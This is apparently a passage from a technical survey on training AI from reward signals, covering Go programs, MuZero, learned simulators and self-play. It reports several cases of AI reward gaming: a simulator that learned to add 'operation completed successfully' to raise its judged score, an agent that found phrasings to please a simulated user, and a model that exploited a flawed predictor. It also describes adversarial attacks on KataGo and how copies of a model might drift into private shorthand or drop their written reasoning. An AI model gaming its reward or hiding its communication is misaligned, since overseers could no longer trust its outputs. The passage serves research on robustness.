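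The remaining way to improve an approval-trained player is to find a better judge. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called LoGos to choose Go moves and explain them, with the program KataGo as the judge. They first trained the model on KataGo's analysis of about 10 million positions. Then, during reinforcement learning, a move earned a reward of up to 1 if it was KataGo's first choice, up to 0.8 if it was second or third, and up to 0.6 if it was in the rest of the top ten. Any other move earned 0.1 if the answer was in the right format. The model lost some reward if its estimate of the chance of winning was wrong.

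LoGos chose one of KataGo's candidate moves in 88.6% of 1,000 test positions. A network that imitates top amateurs and professionals did so in 87.8%, effectively a tie given the number of positions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the general language models tested, did so in 34.3%. So a language model can learn to play Go well from approval if the judge is far stronger than the model. KataGo's judgment came mainly from training on wins, so LoGos learned indirectly from the win signal too.

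The model's explanations were much less reliable than its moves. Strong amateurs accepted about 96% of the moves in a sample of its answers, but only a little over half of the explanations. The reward came from KataGo and depended on the moves and the estimates, but not on whether the explanations were right.

Before 2016, human judges of Go had no superhuman program to learn from. Almost all of them would have marked down an early 3-3 invasion, so neither a larger panel nor more comparisons would have corrected the mistake. They might have changed their minds if someone had shown them the results of a thousand games with the invasion and a thousand without. But then their approval would have been based on who won, and a program could have learned from the results directly.

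## Exploits that beat superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the open-source Go program that researchers used to grade professionals' moves, is far stronger than any person in ordinary games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program solely to beat it. Amateurs can beat this second program, but it won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

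KataGo's weakness came from a kind of position that its training hardly ever reached. The reward was not at fault, because KataGo was trained mainly to win, which is the right goal in Go.

### Eyes, living groups and rings

An *eye* is an empty point or small empty area that one group surrounds. The diagram shows the top-left corner of the board, with X for Black, O for White and a dot for an empty point.

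```
 . X . X O
 X X X X O
 O O O O O
```

Black's group has two liberties, and each is a separate eye. White would have to fill both to capture the group, but can't fill either one first, because a white stone there would have no liberties and would capture nothing. Players call such a group *alive*. If the group had only one eye, White could surround it and then capture it by filling the eye, its last liberty. A group that can't make two eyes or escape is *dead*, and players usually leave it on the board rather than capture it.

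A *cyclic group* is a group whose stones form a closed ring, usually around some enemy stones:

```
 . O O O O O O .
 O X X X X X X O
 O X O O O . X O
 O X O O O O X O
 O X X X X X X O
 . O O O O O O .
```

The 16 black stones in the ring and the seven white stones inside it share their only liberty. The outer white stones have liberties elsewhere. Whoever's turn it is plays on the shared liberty and captures the other group. If that player is Black, capturing the seven stones gives the ring room for two eyes.

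In real games both groups have more liberties, so the owner of the ring has to act several moves earlier, which KataGo often fails to do. Wang and colleagues found that it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then drops sharply, often just one move before the capture, too late to save the ring.

David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that this happens because the network may count a ring's liberties more than once. The network works out how safe a group is by passing information between neighbouring points, layer by layer, and in a ring that information can travel all the way back to where it started. The network could then evaluate a ring with two liberties as if it had ten.

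Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, which broke the ring in one position but had almost no effect on the score, the groups' liberties or the best next move. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. This is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error, though not that double counting is the mechanism.

### Training a program to beat KataGo

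An *adversary* is a player trained to exploit one particular opponent. Wang and colleagues' adversaries started from random play and learned much as KataGo did, with two changes. They played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which didn't learn from the games, and their tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but didn't use its parameters. During a game, an adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

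The adversaries first played early, weak versions of KataGo so that they had some chance of winning. They moved to a stronger version once they won more than half their games.

The first successful adversary exploited the scoring rules. It secured one corner and left scattered stones in the areas that KataGo surrounded. KataGo, playing without search, passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Because KataGo had not captured the scattered stones, it got no points for the territory around them under the Tromp–Taylor rules. The adversary won 99.9% of its games, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

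Some people suspected that KataGo had passed because it was set up to follow human custom. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off those options, and that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. But a modest amount of search stopped the trick, as did a patch that prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result.

The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program. It learned to make KataGo build a ring, which the adversary then captured. They estimate that training it took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. It played about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

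The table shows its results against KataGo without the patch. *Visits* are the simulations KataGo runs in its tree search before each move. The adversary used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this version of KataGo is superhuman with more than 128 visits. With 10 million, it takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so the adversary's true win rate at 10 million visits could be between about 58% and 84%.

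More search helps KataGo only to a limited extent, because the value estimates that guide the search contain the error. If they rate the ring as safe, the search runs few simulations of moves that would attack or rescue it. The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, each the last point at which it could still have won. When they let it search with 1 billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

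### Amateurs, experts and other programs

The adversary plays badly by ordinary standards. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. On move 20 the adversary began a small group that any player would consider dead, and from move 74 it slowly surrounded KataGo's black stones enclosing that group. Just before move 189, KataGo could still have saved those stones with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find.

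The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat it. The researchers also let the public play it online for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it had a rank of about 17 kyu, roughly a novice's level.

The attack also sometimes worked on programs the adversary had never trained against. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, even though its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of theirs. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program.

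People can learn the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. Pelrine planned to place a small group, let the program surround it, then surround the program's ring of stones and make the ring's capture certain before the program defended it. Pelrine also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

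Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS server, an independently run version of KataGo. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched with 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack against several programs, including FineArt.

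### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its self-play games began from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against a new version with 1,600 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000, still by capturing rings.

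Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Selected positions.** They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained for longer on positions that Wu and others had collected.
- **Repeated rounds.** They trained KataGo against the adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and went through this cycle nine times.
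- **A different network.** KataGo's standard network was *convolutional*, meaning that it builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. The researchers trained a Go program from scratch with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

They then trained new adversaries against each one.

| Defended program | Type of attack | Program's visits | Adversary's wins |
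| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selected positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Selected positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Selected positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Selected positions, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| Selected positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Repeated rounds | Ring | 4,096 | 59% |
| Repeated rounds | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

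In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier whole-board position. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives a list of the moves this rule forbids.

The May 2024 network had already trained on positions from the two attacks that beat the December network, and those attacks had almost stopped working: the old ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. But training the adversary that beat the May network took less than 1% of the compute used to train the network itself, not counting the compute that had gone into an earlier adversary. This new adversary was also better against the December network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits where the older one had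 won 27%. Its higher win rates against the May network therefore don't show that the extra training made KataGo worse.

In the repeated rounds, KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary it trained against, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. The final version also lost about two-thirds of its games against the original KataGo, so the training somewhat weakened its ordinary play. Two other adversaries, trained separately, won more than 80% of games against it at 512 visits but only about 5% at 4,096. The defence therefore stopped some attacks when the program searched enough, but not the one in the table.

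A person can answer all these ring attacks the same way, by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring itself is captured. KataGo had thousands of examples of such positions but didn't learn a rule that covered rings of a new size or shape. Pelrine used one variant to beat the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. Another variant took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, so at least some attacks had become harder to carry out by hand.

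### What self-play fails to test

Self-play improves a program's judgment only in the kinds of positions that self-play reaches. Suppose a ring decides one self-play game in 100,000, and the program misjudges it. If judging the ring correctly would raise the player's chance of winning that game by 90 percentage points, fixing the error would gain only about nine wins per million games, so training provides almost no incentive to correct it. But if an adversary built a ring in every game, the same error would make the program lose nearly all of them.

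Self-play is also unlikely to make rings more common, because both players use the same network. To carry out the attack, one player would have to use a hundred moves to surround a group that it evaluates as safe, and its search would reject most of those moves as wasteful. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that playing an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way may discourage exploration.

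Training on human games may leave the same gap as self-play. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a convolutional network on a million games between strong human players. In a test based on 24 of the original adversary's games, they estimated a 70% chance of a successful attack on this network. Rings are rare in human games too, so the shortage of examples may matter more than whether people or programs played the games.

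The adversary also learned from wins and losses. It had the same kind of reward as KataGo but a different opponent, and it found a flaw that remained after KataGo's 57 million games. Other systems trained only on results also depend on which situations they train in, because even a correct reward provides no information about situations that never arise in training. Good results in familiar situations can't rule out a serious error elsewhere, so developers who want to find such errors need to search for them deliberately.

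These exploits don't justify replacing the win signal with human approval, since a reward model trained on ordinary games would have few rings to learn from. Other systems trained on results may also not have a flaw this easy to exploit. Wang and colleagues' adversary could play a million games against an opponent that never changed, and query its network at will. An attacker without that access, or facing a program that kept learning, would have a harder task. But once someone has found a flaw, others may be able to use it without any special access, as Pelrine's wins show.

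### Whether KataGo was superhuman

The post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* draws the most sweeping conclusion from these defeats. It seems odd to call a program superhuman if a person can reliably beat it under the normal rules. Pelrine's wins are strong evidence for this view, especially the one in which he gave the program a nine-stone head start. The rules of a professional match would have allowed a player to use the same plan.

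Despite this flaw, KataGo had very likely surpassed the best human players at ordinary Go. People had used it since 2019, including professionals who studied with it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the flaw before a machine found it. KataGo is also at least as strong as ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. In 2026, Shin Jinseo still needed a two-stone handicap to win his match against KataGo.

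These facts are consistent if we distinguish average-case from worst-case strength. *Average-case* strength is how well a player does against the opponents and positions that normally come up. *Worst-case* strength is how well it does against the opponent best at exploiting it. KataGo is superhuman in the average case but not in the worst case. The matches that established AlphaGo's strength measured only its average-case strength.

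Tseng and colleagues propose a worst-case standard that doesn't require perfect play. A program is *human-robust* if no one of ordinary skill could take over at any point and, without hindsight, consistently and intentionally do much better. All the programs they tested fail, because an amateur who took over in time would almost always save the ring.

A commenter on the same post asks whether KataGo has one or two errors that more training could remove, or so many that each repair leaves another to find. The evidence suggests something in between, with one persistent family of errors and several shallower ones. The attacks that still work at tens of thousands of visits all use rings. The passing trick and the gift attack exploit separate flaws, but neither works well once KataGo searches deeply. Go programs have also misjudged ladders and certain complicated openings, and Wu dealt with both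 in KataGo by adding information by hand.

The vision transformer was also vulnerable, which is evidence against the idea that the flaw comes from convolutional networks. It lost 78% of its games to a new ring adversary, and 2.5% to the original one at 512 visits, even though the original had never trained against it. In favor of the idea, Wu's explanation fits it, and the open-source programs that first lost to the attack all used convolutional networks. After the transformer result, a commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work, withdrew an earlier suggestion that convolutions were to blame, but noted that the attack on the transformer looked different.

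The type of network may still affect how serious the flaw is. Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional program for comparison, and it became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. Both programs became more vulnerable as their ordinary play improved. The transformer had only 16 layers and much less training than KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a deeper one would do better.

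Ju and colleagues got a more encouraging result by mixing the two designs. Trained on the same human games, their mixed network cut the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But the test used existing games, so the improvement may not hold against new attacks. KataGo's May 2023 version completely stopped the original adversary at 1,600 visits, yet further training produced an adversary that beat it.

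KataGo has changed since these experiments. Its training site announced a very strong new large network in April 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* describes a later transformer-based release that gives stronger analysis and makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Better play in ordinary fights doesn't show whether these networks evaluate rings correctly. Training new adversaries against them would test this.

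## MuZero and what must still be given

AlphaZero's search depends on a program that applies the rules of the game exactly and almost instantly. Few tasks outside games come with such a program. With MuZero, introduced in 2019, DeepMind tried to keep the search without supplying the rules.

In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) point out that AlphaZero's search uses the rules to list the legal moves, work out the next position and recognise a finished game.

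### Searching without the rules

MuZero replaces all three uses with a neural network made of three learned functions.

1. The *representation function*, h, turns what the program has observed, such as recent board positions or screen images, into a block of numbers called a *hidden state*, s⁰.
2. The *dynamics function*, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action. It predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
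3. The *prediction function*, f, takes a hidden state and outputs a probability for each action and a value estimate: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

Suppose MuZero is considering move A in Go and the reply B. It calculates s⁰ from the real board, then s¹ = g(s⁰, A) and s² = g(s¹, B), and evaluates the result with f(s²). It never constructs a board with A and B on it. The search otherwise works much like AlphaZero's.

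Without the rules, the search can try illegal moves or carry on after the game has ended. Illegal moves cause little trouble because the network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. The network also learns to keep predicting the same value once a game is over.

To train the network, the program picks a position from a recorded game and applies h to it once. It then applies g to each of the next five moves that the players really made, and compares its predictions at every step with the record. The loss is

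l_t(θ) = Σₖ [lʳ(u_{t+k}, r_tᵏ) + lᵛ(z_{t+k}, v_tᵏ) + lᵖ(π_{t+k}, p_tᵏ)] + c‖θ‖²

Here t is the starting position and k counts the steps from 0 to 5. The three terms in brackets measure how far the predicted reward is from the true reward u, how far the value estimate is from its target z, and how far the move probabilities are from π, the share of the search's visits that went to each move. The last term keeps the parameters small, as in AlphaGo Zero.

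In board games, z is the final result, and there is no reward term because players score no points during the game. In Atari games, z is the points from the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of the points after that, with later points counting slightly less.

Training pushes the hidden state to include whatever affects good play, in a form that people may not be able to read. If g failed to account for a capture, for example, the predictions for the following moves would be wrong. But this formula doesn't require the hidden state to record where the stones are.

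### MuZero's results

In Go, MuZero finished slightly stronger than AlphaZero, even though its network did less computation for each position in the search. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. MuZero trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, but when both programs had 10 seconds per move in Go, MuZero's search with its learned model still matched AlphaZero's search with the exact rules.

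The Atari results cover 57 video games, with a separate training run for each. A score of 0% matches random button presses, and 100% matches a human tester. R2D2 and LASER were earlier programs that learned without a model of the game.

| Program | Frames of play per game | Median score | Mean score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
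| LASER | 200 million | 431% | not given |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games. The Reanalyze version learns more from limited play by searching old positions again with the latest network.

The learned model seems to have been less accurate in Atari than in Go. In Atari, longer searches improved play only up to about 100 simulations per move, and beyond that play got slightly worse. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this was likely due to errors in the model.

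### What MuZero was still given

MuZero's search uses almost no knowledge of the game rules, but its training process as a whole does use some. Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they describe MuZero as working without any knowledge of the rules.

MuZero still received the list of legal moves in the real position at the start of each search. It had to learn which moves were possible only for positions further down the tree. Its designers also used their knowledge of chess when they gave the network the last 100 positions, instead of AlphaZero's eight, so that it could predict draws correctly.

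MuZero also needed an enormous amount of real play. For each board game, 1,000 of Google's chips generated self-play games, and ordinary software applied the exact rules to every move. In Atari, MuZero trained on 20 billion frames, which is more than ten years of continuous play. So MuZero could search without an exact simulator, but its training still relied on an exact and very fast environment.

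Finally, the reward came from outside the system. MuZero learned to predict who would win and how many points an action would score, but the rules of Go and the Atari software determined the actual winners and scores.

The importance of that reward is clearest in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to cross a room full of hazards and reach a key before scoring any points. MuZero scored 0, as random play does, while the human tester scored about 4,750. A program can correctly predict that its next hundred actions will earn nothing, but that prediction doesn't help it choose which way to go.

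Outside games, Dean reports that MuZero's approach improved YouTube video compression and memory allocation on chips by about 4% each. Software can measure the results of both tasks, so DeepMind could provide a reward.

### Ranking the outcomes of a game

*Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran and colleagues, 2020) changed AlphaZero's method so that it needs only a ranking of outcomes from worst to best, rather than a carefully chosen number for each. The reward for a game is the fraction of recent self-play games that ended worse for the same side, so a result better than 70% of them gets a reward of 0.7.

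They tested this on a small game with two chess kings, in which a player wins by capturing the other king or reaching the far side. They ranked any win above a draw and a quick win above a slow one. The program learned perfect play in about as much time as AlphaZero's method took with a hand-tuned reward for speed. When trained on plain wins and losses, the program took longer to stop stalling in winning positions and never learned to hold out as long as possible in losing ones.

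But people still had to decide that a quick win was better. A ranking also doesn't settle how much risk a quick win is worth. Suppose a side lost 40 of its last 100 games, won 50 slowly and won 10 quickly. A slow win then earns 0.4 and a quick win 0.9. The side would do better to give up a certain slow win for an even chance of a quick win or a loss, which earns 0.45 on average. Schmidt and colleagues offer an optional bonus for winning at all, but somebody has to choose its size.

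### The cost of a million trials

A *language-model agent* is a language model that carries out a task by issuing commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Developers can train one by letting it attempt a task, which may take hours, and rewarding it if the finished work passes a test.

The table below compares the estimated chip costs of Go games and agent tasks. The price of $14.208 per hour for one Nvidia B200 chip comes from *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The Go game lasts 300 moves, with one chip spending 0.1 seconds on each, as in MuZero's training. The four-hour task is invented, and the table gives two versions of it because one chip can often serve several agents at once. The last row is an example from Lin and colleagues, in which each trial tests an idea by training a small language model.

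| Trial | Chip time | Cost of one | Cost of a million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go game | 30 seconds | $0.12 | $118,000 |
| Four-hour task, a tenth of a chip | 0.4 hours | $5.68 | $5.7 million |
| Four-hour task, a whole chip | 4 hours | $56.83 | $57 million |
| Training a small language model | 45 hours | $639 | $639 million |

The Go figure is probably too high, because a B200 is much faster than the chips MuZero used. With 1,000 trials running at once, a million Go games would take about eight hours, while a million four-hour tasks would take more than five months.

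Sharing hardware helps less with some tasks, such as the data-science competitions on which Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) trained agents in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*. One chip can generate text for many attempts at once with little slowdown, but each attempt's code has to run separately, often on its own chip.

An agent also tends to learn less from each trial. A Go game provides a training example for every move, but an agent may get only a single pass or fail for four hours of work. Lin and colleagues use a common training method that compares eight attempts from the same starting point and discards the group if all eight earn the same reward. If an agent passes a test 1% of the time, about 92% of groups contain only failures.

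A language model, however, has already learned a lot from text, so it should need fewer trials than a Go program that starts from random moves. Lin and colleagues estimate that an ordinary training run in their setting would take 25,600 trials. That would cost over $16 million if each trial took 45 chip-hours, but the same number of four-hour tasks would cost between about $145,000 and $1.5 million. Cost alone therefore doesn't rule out training on tasks that take hours, though it becomes a bigger obstacle as tasks get longer. Buying more chips also can't shorten a trial that has to wait for a patient to recover.

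### Learned simulators for language agents

Developers can avoid expensive trials by having a language model predict how a website, a command line or a customer would respond. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) simulates software tools this way, without access to the real ones. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) proposes a similar simulator because real practice is costly and varied tasks are scarce.

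*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen Team at Alibaba, describes a simulator for seven kinds of environment, including web search, command lines and Android phones. Its larger version scored 58.7 out of 100 for how closely its predictions matched real responses, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4. It scored only 37.8 on web search, where it has to predict facts that keep changing.

Even so, practice in the simulator could improve agents' work on real tasks. One agent practised web research in invented worlds, where search results were designed to leave out full answers. It then scored 50.3 on a test of collecting information from the real web, while an agent trained for the same number of steps on a live search engine scored 45.6. But simulation without such detailed instructions did little to help agents that use software tools, whose score on one test fell from 32.4 to 31.5.

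A simulator can be accurate on average and still mislead an agent that trains in it. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes simulators built from 10,000 recorded moments of a four-legged robot walking, none of which was a fall. Policies trained in these simulators had at most about one fall in 512 episodes there. The same policies fell in all 80 episodes under the physics the simulators were meant to copy. As with KataGo and rings, the training data contained too little of the situation that mattered.

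Language agents exploit simulators too. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained with a simulated user whose replies varied little. Its reward rose quickly while its real competence declined, apparently because it had found phrasings that drew favourable replies.

Lin and colleagues measured how such a failure develops. They trained a model to propose improvements to other language models, while a second, fixed model predicted how well each proposal would work. The predictor ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time at first, but only 37% of the time by the end of training, which is worse than chance. In one case it rated a harmful change as helpful, and among proposals for the affected family of models, the share that used the change rose from 30% to 79%.

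MuZero has some protection against this because it keeps playing real games with its latest network. If its model overrates a move, MuZero tends to play it, and the result goes into the training data. Lin and colleagues added a similar correction by periodically running the proposals the predictor rated highest and giving it the results. The share using the harmful change fell to 8%, and the predictor stayed better than chance. Testing randomly chosen proposals instead worked less well, since it could miss the errors training was about to reinforce.

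Yang and colleagues also found that a small amount of real experience made a large difference. The table shows their larger agent's average competition ranking, on a scale where 100 is first place.

| Source of reward | Chip-hours | Average ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real runs only | 1,174 | 18.8 |
| Simulator only | 330 | 16.1 |
| Simulator, with about 10% real runs to correct it | 349 | 21.6 |

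These results suggest that simulators can replace most real trials on some tasks if some real trials continue throughout training. A simulator must meet much stricter requirements to be safe without correction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that if a policy can vary its probabilities freely, any simulator that doesn't rank policies exactly as reality does will put some pair in the wrong order, except in the trivial case where every policy scores the same. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a pair, or that the mistake will be large.

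The paper therefore calculates how far ahead a system can plan without a serious reversal. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point, and we can tolerate reversals of up to ε points. If the simulator's probabilities for what happens next are off by at most δ, planning is safe up to roughly √(ε/δ) steps ahead. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, that is 100 steps. Planning 1,000 steps ahead with the same guarantee would require errors a hundred times smaller.

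If a simulator also determines whether the agent succeeded, any mistake it makes about what counts as success goes into the agent's training data. *From Word to World* (2025) ran this risk when it collected 1,000 successful simulated runs as training examples, because it counted a run as successful if the simulator predicted success. The Qwen Team avoided the problem by building each of its invented worlds around a database and calculating the correct answers from it.

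The Qwen Team had a related problem when training the simulator itself. Another language model judged most of the simulator's predictions, and the simulator learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully" to raise its score. Among other fixes, the team based a tenth of the reward on programs that checked whether predictions were correct.

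## Self-play and the need for an opponent

A program can practise in a simulator, but to learn from wins and losses it also needs an opponent of similar strength. If the program wins a fraction p of its games, with a win counting as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance of the result is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the program learns little from one-sided games. Self-play keeps p near 0.5 without anyone having to choose harder opponents.

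Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *SPIRAL* with a language model that learned simple games. When the model trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, it won no games after 16 steps and 62.5% after 384. In self-play, its win rate against the version from 16 steps earlier was between 50.9% and 52.3% at each check. An even score shows only that the players are well matched, and whether they are also getting better depends on the kind of game.

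### Why self-play suits two-player zero-sum games

Go, chess and shogi are *zero-sum*, meaning one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, each side has an unbeatable strategy if players may choose moves at random. Someone who used these strategies and played both sides equally often would at least break even on average against any opponent.

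Self-play pushes a program towards such a strategy. If its current play has a weakness, the copy on the other side can win by exploiting it, and training then makes the weak moves less likely. The pressure stops only when neither copy can gain by changing its play, a situation called a *Nash equilibrium*. In a two-player zero-sum game, the strategies in a Nash equilibrium are unbeatable, so it doesn't matter that the program has never played a person.

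Human mistakes don't hurt a program that expects good play when the human is its opponent, but they can when the human is its partner. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of each case. In the competitive game, the program picks an option that gets it 3 points if its opponent replies well and 7 if the opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, where both players receive the same score, it picks the option that gets them 8 each if its partner replies well. If the partner blunders, they get 1 each, the worst result available.

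The guarantee holds only for an exact equilibrium. Training only approximates one, which is why self-play could leave KataGo with a weakness that amateurs can exploit.

Self-play can also go in circles. Suppose each new version of a rock-paper-scissors program learns the best reply to the version before it. If the first always plays rock, the second always plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each new version always beats its predecessor, but the fourth is no better than the first.

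Averaging over past versions solves this. A player that picks one of the first three versions at random for each game plays each move a third of the time, and nobody can beat that on average. Training against a pool of past versions works similarly. If half the pool plays rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, the best reply is paper, which wins half its games and loses a fifth, for an average score of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Once enough paper players join the pool, scissors becomes the best reply, and over time the shares approach a third each. The first AlphaGo trained against a pool of its own past versions.

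### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

In the board game *Diplomacy*, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. All players give their orders at the same time. A unit can attack, and it can also support another player's attack, but the support counts only if it exactly matches the attack that player ordered. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) used self-play, without human games, to train a program called DORA on a version in which players can't talk to each other.

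DORA first played a two-player variant of Diplomacy, France against Austria. It played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand, and scored 78% on average after a correction for luck. Like Go programs, it was still exploitable, and a program trained specifically to beat it won 90.5% of their games.

The seven-player game is also zero-sum, but two players can gain together at the expense of the other five. Suppose two neighbours want to attack a third. Either can attack while the other supports, and both plans work equally well. If both attack or both support, they fail. A group that always uses one plan has no reason to switch, and a newcomer who has learned the other plan will do badly, however skilled they are.

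Bakhtin and colleagues tested this by having one program play in games with six copies of another. Seven equally good players would each score 14.3% on average. DipNet and SearchBot are earlier programs that learned from human games.

| Single player | Six copies of | Single player's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
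| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did slightly worse than average against SearchBots. It did better than average against DipNets, but scored less than half of what SearchBot did against them. These opponents were programs trained on human games, so the results only suggest how DORA would do against people.

The last two rows are the best evidence that conventions are the problem. The same method produced both DORAs from different random starting points, yet each did badly among copies of the other. By contrast, two programs that had each reached an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game would break even against each other.

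Starting from human play helped against some opponents. Another program, which began with networks trained on human games and kept considering human-like moves during training, scored 36.3% against six SearchBots but only 3.2% against six DORAs. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a related method that penalises a program for deviating from a model of human play. The resulting program predicts human moves at least as well as pure imitation does, and plays much better.

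Games with more than two players don't always have this problem. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that self-play produced a superhuman program for six-player poker, where players have much less need to coordinate.

### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll and colleagues tested self-play on a purely cooperative task, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks sharing a kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps and serve the soup for 20 points.

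The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others in small groups that learned to play with each other. They trained a third kind with a model of human behaviour, built from about eight recorded games between people in each kitchen. Then 60 people each played with one type of agent in five kitchens.

The agents trained with the human model scored higher than both other kinds in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Their overall advantage over the self-play agents was significant (p = 0.01). However, the researchers had removed 41 games, many of them because people seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). People also adapted to the self-play agents, which probably made the difference smaller than in an earlier test with simulated partners that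 couldn't adapt.

The self-play agents failed in ways that fit the convention explanation. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited there for soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually moved as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way.

Carroll and colleagues thought training in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss, and later work supports this. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), people in the ring-shaped kitchen scored higher with an agent trained on deliberately different conventions than with an expert human partner. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied the partners and the kitchens, and reported better coordination than earlier methods in a test with 73 people.

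Training an agent with varied partners who all want the same thing doesn't prepare it for people who want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and tries to make tomato soup, which takes more steps. The agent spoils the person's plan because it has practised only with partners who made onion soup.

### Talking to a copy

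Language is usually more like Overcooked than like chess. A speaker and a listener normally both want the listener to understand, and words work only because people share their meanings. Carroll and colleagues mention programs trained together on the cooperative card game *Hanabi*, in which players give each other hints about their cards. The programs used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which a person joining the game would have no way to guess.

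Suppose one copy of a language model summarises a contract, and another copy answers questions about the contract from the summary alone. If both copies are rewarded for correct answers, a private shorthand earns as much reward as clear English, and more if the summary has a length limit. The model learned human conventions from human text and won't necessarily drift away from them, but this reward doesn't encourage it to keep them. Nor does it encourage the model to include information that a human reader would want but the questions don't cover.

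Competition doesn't keep text readable either. When Liu and colleagues left out a correction for each side's usual results, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and it gave its moves without explanation. The cause was unstable training, not a private code, but a win signal rewards a move whether or not the model explains it.

### Language models that play games

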